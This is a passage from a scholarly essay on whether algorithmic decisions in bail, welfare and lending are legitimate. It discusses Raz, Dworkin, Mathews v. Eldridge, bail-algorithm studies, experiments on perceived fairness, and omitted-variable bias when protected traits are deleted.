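In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz defends a related account that he calls the service conception. Its main test is whether people would do better at what they already have reason to do by following an authority than by relying on their own judgment. A hiker has reason to get home safely, so he should turn back if a warden who knows the mountain closes the path before a storm. By the same test, a judge who has reason to jail only dangerous defendants should follow a risk score that identifies them more accurately than she does. That would give the score some authority over the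 judge, but it would not show that the judge has authority over the defendant.

Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises his account for this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but the condition gives instrumentalists their own reason to want openness. They could meet it with less openness than Lazar asks for. If a county published good evidence that its risk score works, people could know that following it was wise without seeing the formula.

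Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If a panel of criminologists would write slightly better bail rules than an elected legislature, then under Raz's test the panel seems to have the better claim to write them, but many people would think the legislature does.

### The harm of being wronged

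Dworkin (1985), in *A Matter of Principle*, looks for a middle position, starting with a puzzle about criminal trials. Innocent people have a right not to be convicted, and juries of 25 might make slightly fewer mistakes than juries of 12. If defendants have a right to the most accurate trial possible, every country violates it to save money. If they have no right to any particular level of accuracy, innocent people's right not to be convicted is worth much less than it seems.

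Dworkin imagines a society that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but chooses its trial procedures by weighing what everyone else would save with a cheaper procedure against the suffering of the people it would wrongly convict. Punishment causes "bare harm", such as pain and lost liberty, whether or not the person is guilty. Dworkin thinks the calculation leaves out the "moral harm" that an innocent person also suffers, which is the injustice itself and does not depend on how anyone feels about it. If a community executes a sick old man for treason he did not commit, the bare harm may be small because he had little life left, but the moral harm is very great.

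Dworkin accepts that framing someone is worse than convicting him by mistake, since it involves a lie and singles him out. But an honest mistake is still an injustice, so a society that cares about moral harm can't ignore it when choosing procedures. He concludes that defendants have a right to trials that give proper weight to the risk of moral harm, and a right to have that weight be consistent with the weight the community gives that risk in the rest of its law. Neither right guarantees the most accurate trial possible.

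The second right could apply to algorithms. Suppose a state spends heavily to avoid convicting innocent people of theft but lets a cheap, unreliable program decide who waits in jail for trial. If harmless defendants have a right to go free, the state is treating similar injustices very differently.

Some bad decisions cause no moral harm. Nobody has a right to stop a new road merely because it spoils the view, so Dworkin would let a government compare costs and benefits when deciding how to consult residents. But once a legislature has said who qualifies for a welfare benefit, those people have a right to it, and an agency that wrongly cuts them off does them an injustice.

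### What a hearing is worth

American courts use a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process a person should get before an agency cuts off a benefit. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. It gave him its reasons and let him reply in writing, then ended his benefits. He could still ask for an oral hearing and would receive back pay if he won, but he would have waited more than a year for the result. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

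The Court said that judges should generally consider three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of any additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two. It thought that disabled workers were usually in less desperate need than people on welfare, to whom it had given the right in 1970 to a hearing before their benefits ended. It also thought that an oral hearing would prevent few mistakes, since these decisions depended mostly on medical evidence that doctors could give in writing. It judged the risk of error by typical cases rather than rare exceptions. It was also concerned that paying for extra hearings might leave less money for people who deserved benefits.

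The risk of error was hard to measure. Claimants who appealed after the agency had reconsidered their cases won 58.6 per cent of the time, but these successful appeals made up only 3.3 per cent of all decisions to deny benefits. Neither figure counts errors in the cases of people who had a good claim but gave up.

An invented example illustrates the balancing. An agency's software stops 1,000 people's benefits a year, and holding a hearing first would prevent 40 mistakes. If each mistake causes hardship equivalent to losing $5,000, the hearings are worth 40 × $5,000 = $200,000. If each hearing costs $300, they cost 1,000 × $300 = $300,000, so the agency need not hold them. Better software would further weaken the case for hearings, because if they prevented only 10 mistakes, they would be worth only $50,000.

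Dworkin thought that if the Court meant an ordinary calculation like this one, it had left out moral harm. In the example, preventing each of the 40 mistakes costs $7,500 ($300,000 ÷ 40). The hearings would be justified if the injustice of each mistake mattered at least as much as another $2,500 of hardship. Dworkin did not claim that Eldridge should have won, since even giving moral harm its proper weight might not justify a full hearing.

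The hardship is also easy to underestimate. Justice William Brennan's dissent pointed to signs that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay a year later would not have undone that harm.

Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, complains that the test emphasises technique and neglects the values that due process might serve. The invented calculation, for instance, gives no weight to letting a claimant speak if her words would change nothing. But apart from the balancing, the U.S. Supreme Court also said that people must get some kind of hearing before they finally lose their property. The dispute was over whether Eldridge should have had his sooner.

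### Judges against an algorithm

If results matter most, we need to know whether algorithms would improve them. Ludwig and Mullainathan's *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) revisits a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City that they conducted with Jon Kleinberg and others. The study found that judges released many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. It also found that the share of defendants released was nearly 25 percentage points higher among the most lenient fifth of judges than among the strictest fifth.

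The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to focus on under New York law. Testing it was difficult because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back if released. The researchers also could not assume that he would have behaved like a released defendant with a similar file, since the judge might have noticed something that was not in the file.

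The researchers avoided this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who received similar cases because the courts assigned them more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers start with the 90 defendants the lenient judges released and have the algorithm choose ten more to jail. They know how the remaining 80 behaved because a judge released them, so they can count how many missed court and compare that with the number who did among the strict judges' 80.

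Using simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court appearances by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people than the judges did, or jail up to about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed appearances. It also improved on the judges' record for rearrests, violent crime and racial disparities. The simulations assumed that the algorithm's choices would take effect.

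Real tools have done much worse. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the tools' record in American criminal justice disappointing. Many are no more accurate than judges or have no effect on what happens to defendants, and in some places judges returned to their old habits within a few years. Ludwig and Mullainathan mostly blame poor design and weak regulation. Medicines have to pass randomised trials before doctors can prescribe them, but no similar rule applies to risk scores.

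A common design mistake is to predict only part of what matters to a decision. For example, a prediction of reoffending is more useful for bail than for sentencing, where judges also consider remorse, blame and what the offender deserves.

It is also hard to decide when a judge should overrule a tool. She may have important information that the tool lacks, or she may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Counting missed court appearances isn't enough to tell which, because a judge who jails more people will have fewer missed appearances even if she chooses badly. Researchers therefore compare her decisions with the algorithm's at the same release rate.

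In November 2019, New York introduced a new tool that Ludwig and Mullainathan had helped to develop. The old tool had recommended release for 32 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants. The new one, using thresholds the city had chosen, recommended release for 83.9 per cent of Black defendants and 83.5 per cent of white defendants. But the judges' decisions produced a gap of three percentage points in favour of white defendants. An instrumentalist would have to judge the city's bail system by those decisions, however good the recommendations were.

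Ludwig and Mullainathan do not think that good results excuse secrecy. They say "it's a complicated black box" is not an acceptable explanation when a court jails someone partly because of an algorithm. They also see a practical benefit in openness, because people with access to an algorithm can find and correct its biases more easily than a judge's.

### Knowing why a decision is right

Seeing how an algorithm reached a decision may not help anyone tell whether the decision is correct. Some philosophers therefore argue that systems should be justifiable instead of transparent, meaning that they should help people understand why their decisions are right.

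One proposal uses the example of a man with late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might let him live a few years longer, but it would spoil his enjoyment of food, which is central to his culture and his life with other people. A system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which is correlated with such preferences. He might reject this good advice if he learned only that the system had used his ethnicity, but a reminder of what chemotherapy would do to his meals could help him see why the advice suited him. Under the proposal, a second program writes the justification afterwards, and it need not describe how the first program reached its recommendation.

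These philosophers argue that justifications serve all the usual purposes of transparency at least as well:

- Auditors can check for consistent treatment by comparing the reasons given in many cases, as they do with human officials, whose minds they can't read.
- A loan applicant can plan better if she knows what credit score a reasonable lender would require than if she knows that the model counts her race, which she can't change.
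- She can challenge a refusal by showing that the reasons for it are false or inadequate.
- Officials who can check the reasons can take responsibility for the decision, which makes them more trustworthy.

The proposal relies on an official who checks each justification and can reject the recommendation. It also works better for some decisions than for others. The cancer patient's own values determine which treatment is right for him, but a bank could reasonably require a credit score of either 660 or 720. A biased system could hold white applicants to the lower standard and Black applicants to the higher one, and give a sensible reason every time. The philosophers discuss a similar case and reply that regular audits would expose the inconsistency. Audits might satisfy a regulator, but a Black applicant rejected with a score of 680 would see only a reasonable explanation.

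### Where each side has to give way

Suppose a retired statistician breaks into a county's computer system and changes the bail orders. She releases only people who return to court and jails only people who would have fled. An instrumentalist can still condemn her, because less able people might copy her and the county can't know that she is reliable. Now suppose she publishes a long, flawless record and the county can keep everyone else out. Stone and Mittelstadt would say that she still isn't entitled to decide. The instrumentalist must either let her continue or concede that authorisation matters for its own sake.

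A court that decides verdicts by tossing a coin will sometimes convict a guilty person. Instrumentalists, who judge a procedure by its likely results, can easily explain why the court shouldn't do this, since it would convict half of all innocent defendants. Dworkin gives the coin toss as a clear violation of the right to have trials take moral harm seriously. It is harder to explain how the court wronged the guilty defendant, who was never at risk of a wrongful conviction.

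Dworkin considers an even harder case, in which officials punish someone without a trial for a crime they are certain he committed. He admits that this seems unjust, and that it would be artificial to blame the risk of error when there was none. This brings him closer to Meyerson, who thinks it is wrong to convict anyone without hearing them. Dworkin suggests that the injustice has to do with officially condemning a person's character without hearing from him, but leaves open exactly what the harm is.

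Instrumentalists must either dismiss this intuition or concede that a hearing has some value apart from its results. The concession might not extend far beyond criminal trials. An agency that stops a woman's benefits because she has recovered does not condemn her, although it would if it accused her of fraud.

A flawless procedure that usually gives the wrong answer is a problem for proceduralists. Suppose a legislature authorises a risk score, publishes the formula and applies it to everyone, and every defendant gets a full hearing and an appeal, but the score misclassifies 70 of every 100 defendants. Flipping a coin would misclassify only 50 on average, and reversing the score's recommendations would misclassify only 30.

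Appeals and public scrutiny would probably soon expose the problem, as a proceduralist might reply, but that is a reason to value them for their results. If voters see the figures and keep using the score anyway, anyone who thinks a fair procedure is sufficient must accept that the court may go on jailing harmless people. Lazar avoids this conclusion because he also requires power to serve justified ends. Proceduralists who follow him must concede that results set a minimum standard wherever a decision has a right answer. They can reject such a standard only where there is no right answer, as when a lottery allocates a few places among equally deserving applicants.

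Somebody still has to decide how many mistakes are too many. Dworkin would often leave this to a majority vote, because voting is a fair way to settle a moral question that reasonable people disagree about. But he thinks a vote is fair only if everyone faces roughly the same risk of injustice, or at least if no distinct group faces a much greater risk. That condition is hard to meet in a place like Broward County, where false positives were much more common among Black defendants.

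## Whether a fair process makes people accept an unfavourable decision

Supporters of fair procedures often predict that people turned down by a court or bank will accept the decision more readily if the process was fair. The Swedish experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues gave this prediction only modest support, but they concerned decisions about whole groups. Other researchers have tested it on decisions about one person, including many made by algorithms. They measure perceived legitimacy or perceived fairness, so their results don't show who is entitled to decide.

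### Inputs, outcomes and appeals

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, compared the effect of a bad outcome with the effects of several parts of the process. They ran nine surveys on Mechanical Turk, with 384 to 538 people in each. Every respondent read 20 to 30 very short stories, each about a company's decision, and used a slider to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The slider ran from −100 to +100, but respondents could not see the numbers.

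The survey software built each story from randomly chosen elements. In one story, a program might reject an applicant for a grocery store job, base the decision partly on the day of the week, and let the applicant appeal to a review board. Other stories were about insurance claims, online advertisements, music playlists and videos a platform might take down. Because the elements varied independently, Martin and Waldman could estimate how many points each one added or removed on average.

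Different surveys varied different ingredients, because one as provocative as race might hide the effects of the others. These are the results of the five surveys that varied the outcome. The figures compare a bad outcome with a good one, race and the day of the week with the person's online activity, and an appeal with only telling the person that a program made the decision.

| What varied, besides the type of decision | Bad outcome | Race | Day of the week | Appeal |
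|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −43.9 | | | |
| Outcome and safeguards | −27.4 | | | +8.3 |
| Outcome and inputs | −15.2 | −42.4 | −32.2 | |
| Outcome, inputs and safeguards | −16.7 | −39.6 | −22.9 | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Outcome and inputs, with a person deciding | −12.9 | −40.3 | −31.3 | |

When respondents knew only what kind of decision it was and how it turned out, a bad outcome lowered their ratings by 43.9 points. The outcome mattered much less once some of the stories mentioned race or the day of the week. Using race then lowered ratings by well over twice as much as a bad outcome did, and even using the day of the week lowered them more than a bad outcome did. A good outcome did not make up for a bad input, since decisions that favoured someone partly because of race had an average rating of −34, while decisions that went against someone, with no mention of a dubious input,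 averaged −4.

Respondents rated bad outcomes higher when the person could appeal, with an average of 18, compared with −4 when the stories mentioned no safeguard. That was still only about half the average for good outcomes. The two figures come from different surveys with different respondents, and the 22-point gain combines the effect of an appeal with the effect of hearing about any safeguard. Compared with simple notice in the same survey, an appeal added 8.3 points, but it added almost nothing when the decision used race.

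The other safeguards did no better. In the survey that varied only outcomes and safeguards, an annual audit for bias added 3 points, an impact assessment subtracted 4.6, and a professional overseer made no significant difference. Martin and Waldman had expected all of them to help, though they had also considered that people might see them as serving the company.

They conclude that lawmakers should consider limiting which inputs companies may use, instead of relying on procedural safeguards. They treat inputs as substance and only the safeguards as procedure. But if inputs count as part of the process, the surveys show that they mattered more than the outcome, while the parts of the process that regulators most often require hardly mattered. The surveys also suggest that a process can destroy legitimacy more easily than it can create it.

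The reason the inputs mattered so much is less clear. Respondents may have rated the use of race lower because they knew it is usually illegal in hiring, but that would not explain their reaction to the day of the week, which is merely irrelevant. Albach found that people mostly judge an input by whether it makes decisions more accurate, and a company that bases hiring on the day of the week will probably choose worse employees. Respondents may therefore have objected to bad inputs partly because they expected bad results.

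The outcomes in these stories also happened to somebody else, and some were trivial. The gap between good and bad outcomes was about 60 points for advertisements and playlists but only 27 for hiring and insurance. Respondents were doubtful about letting a program make the more important decisions, even when the outcome was good.

### Reasons and the right to contest

A person whose application has failed may want an explanation as well as an appeal. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested the effect of giving reasons on 4,250 people in Germany, recruited to match the population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student applying for a master's course. Half the participants then read a letter from the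 authority signed by an official, and the other half read one stating that the decision was fully automated.

All five versions of the letter refused the mother a place. The first gave no reasons. The second added only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and the third set out its general criteria. The fourth gave these criteria and a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result. In her case, she might have got a place if she had considered centres further from home. The fifth gave the criteria and the actual reason, that the centres she had chosen were full.

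Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two. Across all three stories, the letters raised the rating by these amounts compared with a letter that gave no reasons:

| Content of the letter | Official decides | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of the regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
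| Criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and the actual reason | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Giving people reasons specific to their case raised perceived fairness most, and it did so more for automated decisions than for human ones. Automated decisions scored roughly half a point lower than human decisions without these reasons, but giving them reduced the gap to about 0.2 and almost eliminated it in the story about the student. An agency that automates its decisions could therefore avoid much of the loss in perceived fairness by giving each person such reasons.

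The sentence about applicable regulations also raised the ratings, although the applicant learns from it only that the authority obeyed the law. When an official had decided the student's application, that sentence raised them about as much as reasons specific to her case. This gives some support to MacCoun's warning that institutions can exploit people's concern for fair treatment.

The reason in the mother's letter was also easy to accept, because nobody is to blame when a daycare centre is full. A letter telling a defendant that he must stay in jail partly because of his friends' criminal records would be just as specific, but it might make him angrier than no explanation.

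In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested explanations together with human oversight and a right to contest. They asked 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whom a bank refused a loan in every version of the scenario. They used a fictional customer because earlier researchers, including Wang and colleagues, had found that people's judgments of fairness depend on whether the result favours them. The versions differed in whether the bank explained how much each piece of information had counted, whether an employee checked uncertain cases, and whether Kim could contest the result. Kim wanted the loan for a house in some versions and for a holiday in others.

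Explanations improved people's ratings of the information Kim received, and the right to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. The effects were fairly large. The right to contest accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in the procedure ratings that the other factors left unexplained. It made no significant difference whether the same system reconsidered the case with new information from Kim or a new person decided it afresh. The purpose of the loan, a house or a holiday, also made no detectable difference.

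Part of the effect of contesting comes from how Yurrita and colleagues measured procedural fairness. They averaged the answers to seven questions, including one about whether the applicant, Kim, could get the decision corrected. People naturally said that Kim could do this more easily when the bank allowed it, and the answers to that question changed far more than the others. Ratings of whether Kim had a voice also rose, but only from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65 on a scale from −3 to 3, so most people apparently still thought that Kim had little say.

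Yurrita and colleagues also mention an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several kinds of appeal made a decision seem fairer to the people it affected. The results may be compatible, because someone reading about a bank may give it credit for having an appeals process, while someone who has to use that process may care more about whether it works.

### A person or a program

Many people say they want a human being involved, but the experiments disagree about whether this makes a decision seem fairer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 American Mechanical Turk workers about sending police to high-crime areas, admitting pupils to a school and deciding where refugees should live. They did not reveal any outcomes, so respondents could judge only the procedure. These were the average fairness ratings out of 7:

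- 5.20 when an official always analysed the case as well as consulting an algorithm
- 4.89 when an official decided alone
- 4.84 when an official usually just relied on the algorithm
- 4.64 when the algorithm decided and nobody could overrule it.

All four ratings were above the middle of the scale, and the largest difference between them was a little over half a point. The combination of an official and an algorithm got the highest rating, partly because respondents expected it to be more accurate. But they rated an algorithm alone as less fair than an official alone, even though they expected the two to be about equally accurate. People therefore seem to care about something in the process besides accuracy, although this experiment doesn't show what it is or whether they would still care about it after an unfavourable decision.

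Yurrita and colleagues found no benefit from human oversight. If anything, it made people slightly less likely to think the bank was consistent and unbiased. Their results probably differ from Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's in large part because the studies tested different types of oversight. The bank employee reviewed only cases in which the program had low confidence, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's highest-rated official analysed every case. In their study, an official who usually relied on the algorithm was rated no higher than one who worked without it.

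People's views may also depend on who would otherwise make the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer university admissions decisions than a committee. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser on traffic enforcement. When a picture suggested that the local police had too few Black officers, Black participants preferred an automated camera to an officer.

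A British experiment found a similar pattern. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) gave 642 people one of two stories about the police. In one, a sergeant decides to stop and search some men who look suspicious. In the other, an inspector decides to send more officers to a crime hotspot. The officer relies on either his own experience or an algorithm. The search finds either nothing or items someone could use to commit a crime, and the extra officers either cut crime by 16 per cent or make no difference.

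People trusted the inspector's decision much less when an algorithm made it, but they trusted the decision to search equally whether or not an algorithm made it. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial disparities in stop and search and may therefore be more willing to let an algorithm decide.

People's trust depended more on whether the decision worked than on who made it. On a trust scale with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of around 0.8, success raised trust by 0.46, while having an officer decide instead of an algorithm raised it by 0.31. Success also made the decision seem less biased, by about 0.2 on a similar scale. Yet the sergeant could not have known what he would find, and finding something doesn't show that he chose the men impartially. People were apparently judging the process by its result. This makes it hard for any institution to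 protect its reputation with a good process alone, because a run of bad results may convince people that the process was bad too.

Hobson and colleagues measured whether bystanders approve of successful policing, not whether people accept decisions against themselves. A successful search is unfavourable to the person caught. Similarly, a defendant awaiting trial and a neighbour who fears him may want opposite results from the same risk score.

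### From fairness ratings to acceptance

Someone may think a refusal is fair and still contest it, or think it is unfair and give up because contesting it would be too expensive. Most of these researchers asked only about fairness, and they didn't all define it the same way. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and found that the definitions varied widely. Most of the studies took place in the United States and nearly all in Western democracies, so little is known about how people elsewhere react.

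Respondents may not separate the concepts as carefully as researchers do. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, ratings of the decision and ratings of the applicant's treatment had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Someone who dislikes a refusal may give everything a low rating. As Esaiasson and colleagues argued, varying the process itself is more informative.

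*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) examines losers' consent, political scientists' term for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision. It also distinguishes trust from compliance. The 181 participants, all online workers in the United States, voted on whether to raise the minimum wage to 30 dollars an hour, whether employers should consider race and gender to combat inequality, and whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. Participants were told on screen that they had lost, regardless of how they voted.

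About half the participants first explored a chart of other people's views on each proposal. An AI model had predicted these views from interviews, and participants could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. About half had also given such an interview, talking to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes. The AI was meant to help people understand one another and did not make the decision.

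Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the chart trusted the decision 0.71 standard deviations more than those who only voted and learned the result. They also said they were more willing to abide by it, but only by 0.34 standard deviations, and a difference that large could arise by chance about 6 times in 100. The policies were imaginary, so this measured only what people said they would do. Their support for the policies did not measurably change.

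Based on Thibaut and Walker's research, one would expect people who had both given an interview and seen the chart to react best. The interview did make people feel more heard, but the chart raised interviewees' trust by only about 0.18, roughly a quarter of its effect on the others. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview gave them a greater stake in the process, so they took losing harder. One participant said she would feel heard only if the vote went her way. Giving people a say could therefore backfire if it leads them to expect a result they don't get.

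The experiment was also partly staged. Fulay and colleagues chose which interviews to show so that the crowd would appear to disagree with each participant. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw mostly opponents, and vice versa. The recordings were real, and this was a sensible way to give every participant an unfavourable result, but it means the chart increased trust in a result that the researchers had fixed in advance. A dishonest government could do the same, and its citizens would probably have no way to tell.

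### When people are judging their own results

A refusal is easier to accept when it happens to someone else. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants had a small personal stake in the result. In a laboratory, 71 people took part in 23 groups, and an algorithm divided up snacks and drinks worth between one and five dollars each, which they could keep. Everyone first assigned points to the items to show how much they wanted them. They rated the fairness of the result when they received it, again after an explanation, and again after a chance to change it.

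The explanation consisted of a diagram of how the algorithm worked and a table of everyone's points and who got what. In interviews, participants said that the diagram alone did not convince them that the result was fair. The table made the result seem fairer to some participants and less fair to others. One woman had wondered whether she got so much because of her sex, until she saw that the other person wanted only a few particular items. Others were content with getting their first choice until they saw that someone else had received far fewer points, or far more.

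This differs from Henning and Langenbach's finding that specific reasons consistently help, probably because people learned different things. The mother's letter gave a harmless reason and didn't reveal who had got the places, while Lee's table let people compare their results with everyone else's. Openness can make an unequal result look worse if it reveals an inequality people hadn't noticed.

The table also changed whom people blamed. Twelve participants blamed bad results on whoever had assigned the points, including themselves, rather than on the algorithm. That may be reasonable when people are dividing up snacks, but a welfare office could avoid blame for a confusing form if claimants blamed themselves for the mistakes it caused.

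Being able to change the result raised perceived fairness in every group, although only five of the 23 groups changed anything. Some participants had tried other divisions and found none better. Others valued hearing why people wanted particular items. People who reject an algorithm's decision may therefore come to accept it if they can look for a better one and fail. But Lee and colleagues always followed the same order and had no comparison group that only talked for a while, so the discussion may have mattered more than being able to change the result. The setting also suited cooperation, whereas a defendant can't sit down with the court and try out other ways of deciding who goes to jail.

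Disappointment can also change how people react to an explanation. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Kizilcec of students who graded one another's work. Explaining how an algorithm adjusted the grades increased the students' trust. Showing them the original grades as well as the adjustments reduced trust among students whose grades were lower than they expected.

Something similar happened to pupils throughout England in 2020, with far more at stake. The COVID-19 pandemic had prevented normal exams, so an algorithm calculated grades for A-levels, the exams that pupils usually take at 18 and that universities use to choose students. Hobson and colleagues report that it downgraded almost 40 per cent of the results. After a public outcry, the authorities replaced the algorithm's grades with the ones teachers had predicted.

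Pupils could compare the algorithm's grades with their teachers' predictions, whereas a mother who fails to get a daycare place usually has no such comparison. Because the pupils could judge the outcome directly, fairness heuristic theory would predict that even a well-designed process would do little to reconcile them to their grades. The episode may also have affected later research. Hobson and colleagues ran their experiment that November, when many participants would have remembered the algorithm's effect on exam results.

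But the protests may have been about the process as well as the results. A pupil who expected an A and got a C could object to the C, or to not being allowed to take the exam. Replacing the algorithm's grades with teachers' predictions addressed the lower grades and also changed the process, so we can't tell from the public's response which complaint mattered more. In an ordinary year, many pupils also get lower grades than they hoped for, but they have sat the exam, and there is no national demand for the government to withdraw the results.

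## Whether leaving out disputed inputs makes a model's reasoning fair

When people object to a feature, the simplest response is to delete it. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness" if the feature is a protected trait such as race or sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses the legal term "anti-classification" for the underlying rule that two people who differ only in a protected trait must get the same decision. A developer can follow this rule by removing the trait's column from the data. But the other columns may carry much of the same information, and a model without the trait may make worse mistakes about the people the rule is supposed to protect.

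### How a deleted feature keeps its influence

Suppose a bank predicts how many payments a borrower will miss next year. Let x be the number she missed last year, and a the number of her close relatives who have defaulted on a loan. Many people would object to using a. Suppose also that the best prediction from both features is

missed payments = 0.5x + 0.2a

and that borrowers have, on average, 0.3 more defaulting relatives for each payment they missed. If the bank deletes a and trains the model again, the weight on x absorbs part of its effect:

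new weight on x = 0.5 + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56

The extra 0.06 is the deleted feature's weight multiplied by the rate at which that feature rises with the one the bank kept. Statisticians call this extra amount omitted-variable bias.

Suppose two borrowers have each missed two payments, and one has no defaulting relatives while the other has three. The original model predicts 1.0 missed payments for the first and 1.6 for the second. The new model predicts 2 × 0.56 = 1.12 for both. The bank no longer treats them differently because of their relatives, which may be all that some objectors wanted. But the model now predicts more missed payments for the first borrower because people with her record tend to have relatives who default, even though she has none.

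The bank could keep the weight at 0.5 by training the model on both features and then entering the same value of a for everyone. It would have to collect information about people's relatives to do this, and its predictions would be less accurate than with a weight of 0.56.

A closer proxy can preserve much more information about the deleted trait. The Adult dataset, which researchers often use, contains American census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that its "relationship" column often contains the word "husband" or "wife". Deleting the "sex" column therefore removes very little information about a person's sex.

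Developers could also delete the proxies, but it is hard to know where to stop. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that nearly every commonly used feature is at least partly correlated with some protected trait, and that even a strong correlation may not make a feature illegitimate, as with education in hiring. Wang and colleagues tried keeping only features whose correlation with the protected trait was below 0.10, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the COMPAS data, they had to raise the limit to 0.20 because the features were so closely related to race, and this left three of the seven features. A model using only those three still predicted reoffending at rates that differed by 18 percentage points between African-American and other defendants. The recorded reoffending rates of the two groups differed by 13 points.

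Leaving out information can even be a way to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank never uses race, but it can turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in areas where many people default.

Omitted variables can also mislead anyone checking a decision-maker for discrimination. An auditor who ignores income when reviewing a bank's loan decisions may mistake the effect of income differences for racial bias. But if the bank has no good reason to refuse people from a certain neighbourhood, an auditor who adjusts for neighbourhood may hide the bias she is looking for. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) propose estimating how well each decision would serve the decision-maker's legitimate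 goal, then comparing groups after adjusting for that estimate alone. They then check how much unmeasured factors could change the result. Using records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, they show that the usual tests can mislead.

Developers can penalise features while choosing them, instead of listing forbidden proxies. In *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (2021), Clara Belitz, Lan Jiang and Nigel Bosch proposed a method that adds features one at a time. It takes each feature's gain in accuracy and subtracts any increase in unfairness, multiplied by an "unfairness weight" that the developer chooses. For example, a feature that adds three points of accuracy and two points of unfairness has a net benefit of 1 at a weight of 1 (3 − 2) and a net loss of 1 at a weight of 2 (3 − 4). They found that higher weights made the method less likely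 to select sensitive features. But the method measures unfairness by the model's results, so it could favour a protected trait that narrows the gap between groups.

### When the missing trait misleads

Leaving out a trait can also harm people whom the information would have helped. Women often reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found this effect in COMPAS scores from Broward County, where fewer than 50 per cent of the women who scored seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored roughly two points lower.

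Whether this changes a decision depends on the risk threshold the court uses. If detaining someone prevents a crime with probability r, detention is worthwhile when r is at least the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. A court that thinks preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm should therefore detain people whose risk is at least 50 per cent. It should then detain the men who scored seven and release the women. A court that ignored sex would have to treat them alike, so it would either detain lower-risk women or release higher-risk men.

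Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a risk score should include sex where it improves the prediction, as some tools in Wisconsin do. They also notice a tension between calling for data that represent every group and calling for protected traits to be left out. If sex didn't help predict risk once the other features were known, a developer could train an accurate model on men alone and use it for women. Having enough women in the data therefore matters most when sex does help predict risk.

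Someone can accept all these figures and still object to the use of sex. Suppose a bank takes two points off every woman's credit score, and one woman passes with thirty points to spare. Deleting her sex from the file would not have changed her result, but she could still say that the bank wronged her by holding her sex against her. Grant and colleagues' duties of consideration would support her claim. American constitutional law also gives the objection some weight. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that courts treat government decisions explicitly based on race or sex as suspect, although the government can sometimes justify them by showing that they serve an important enough purpose.

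The objection to using a protected trait is harder to sustain when omitting it sends someone to jail. If a risk score includes sex, a court could jail a man and release a woman who gave identical answers, and he could reasonably complain that his sex decided the outcome. If the score ignores sex, the court could jail her too, even though it had the information to see that she was a lower risk. Anyone who would always exclude sex has to hold that his complaint is more serious than hers. A presumption against using protected traits is easier to defend, with courts free to set it aside when using the trait would clearly prevent needless detention.

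### Comparing how a model weighs features

A model that leaves out race may still rely heavily on a proxy for it, while one that includes race may give it almost no weight. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that a model is procedurally fair to two groups if it reaches its predictions in a similar way for similar people in each. Researchers often call the arithmetic that produces a prediction the model's "reasoning".

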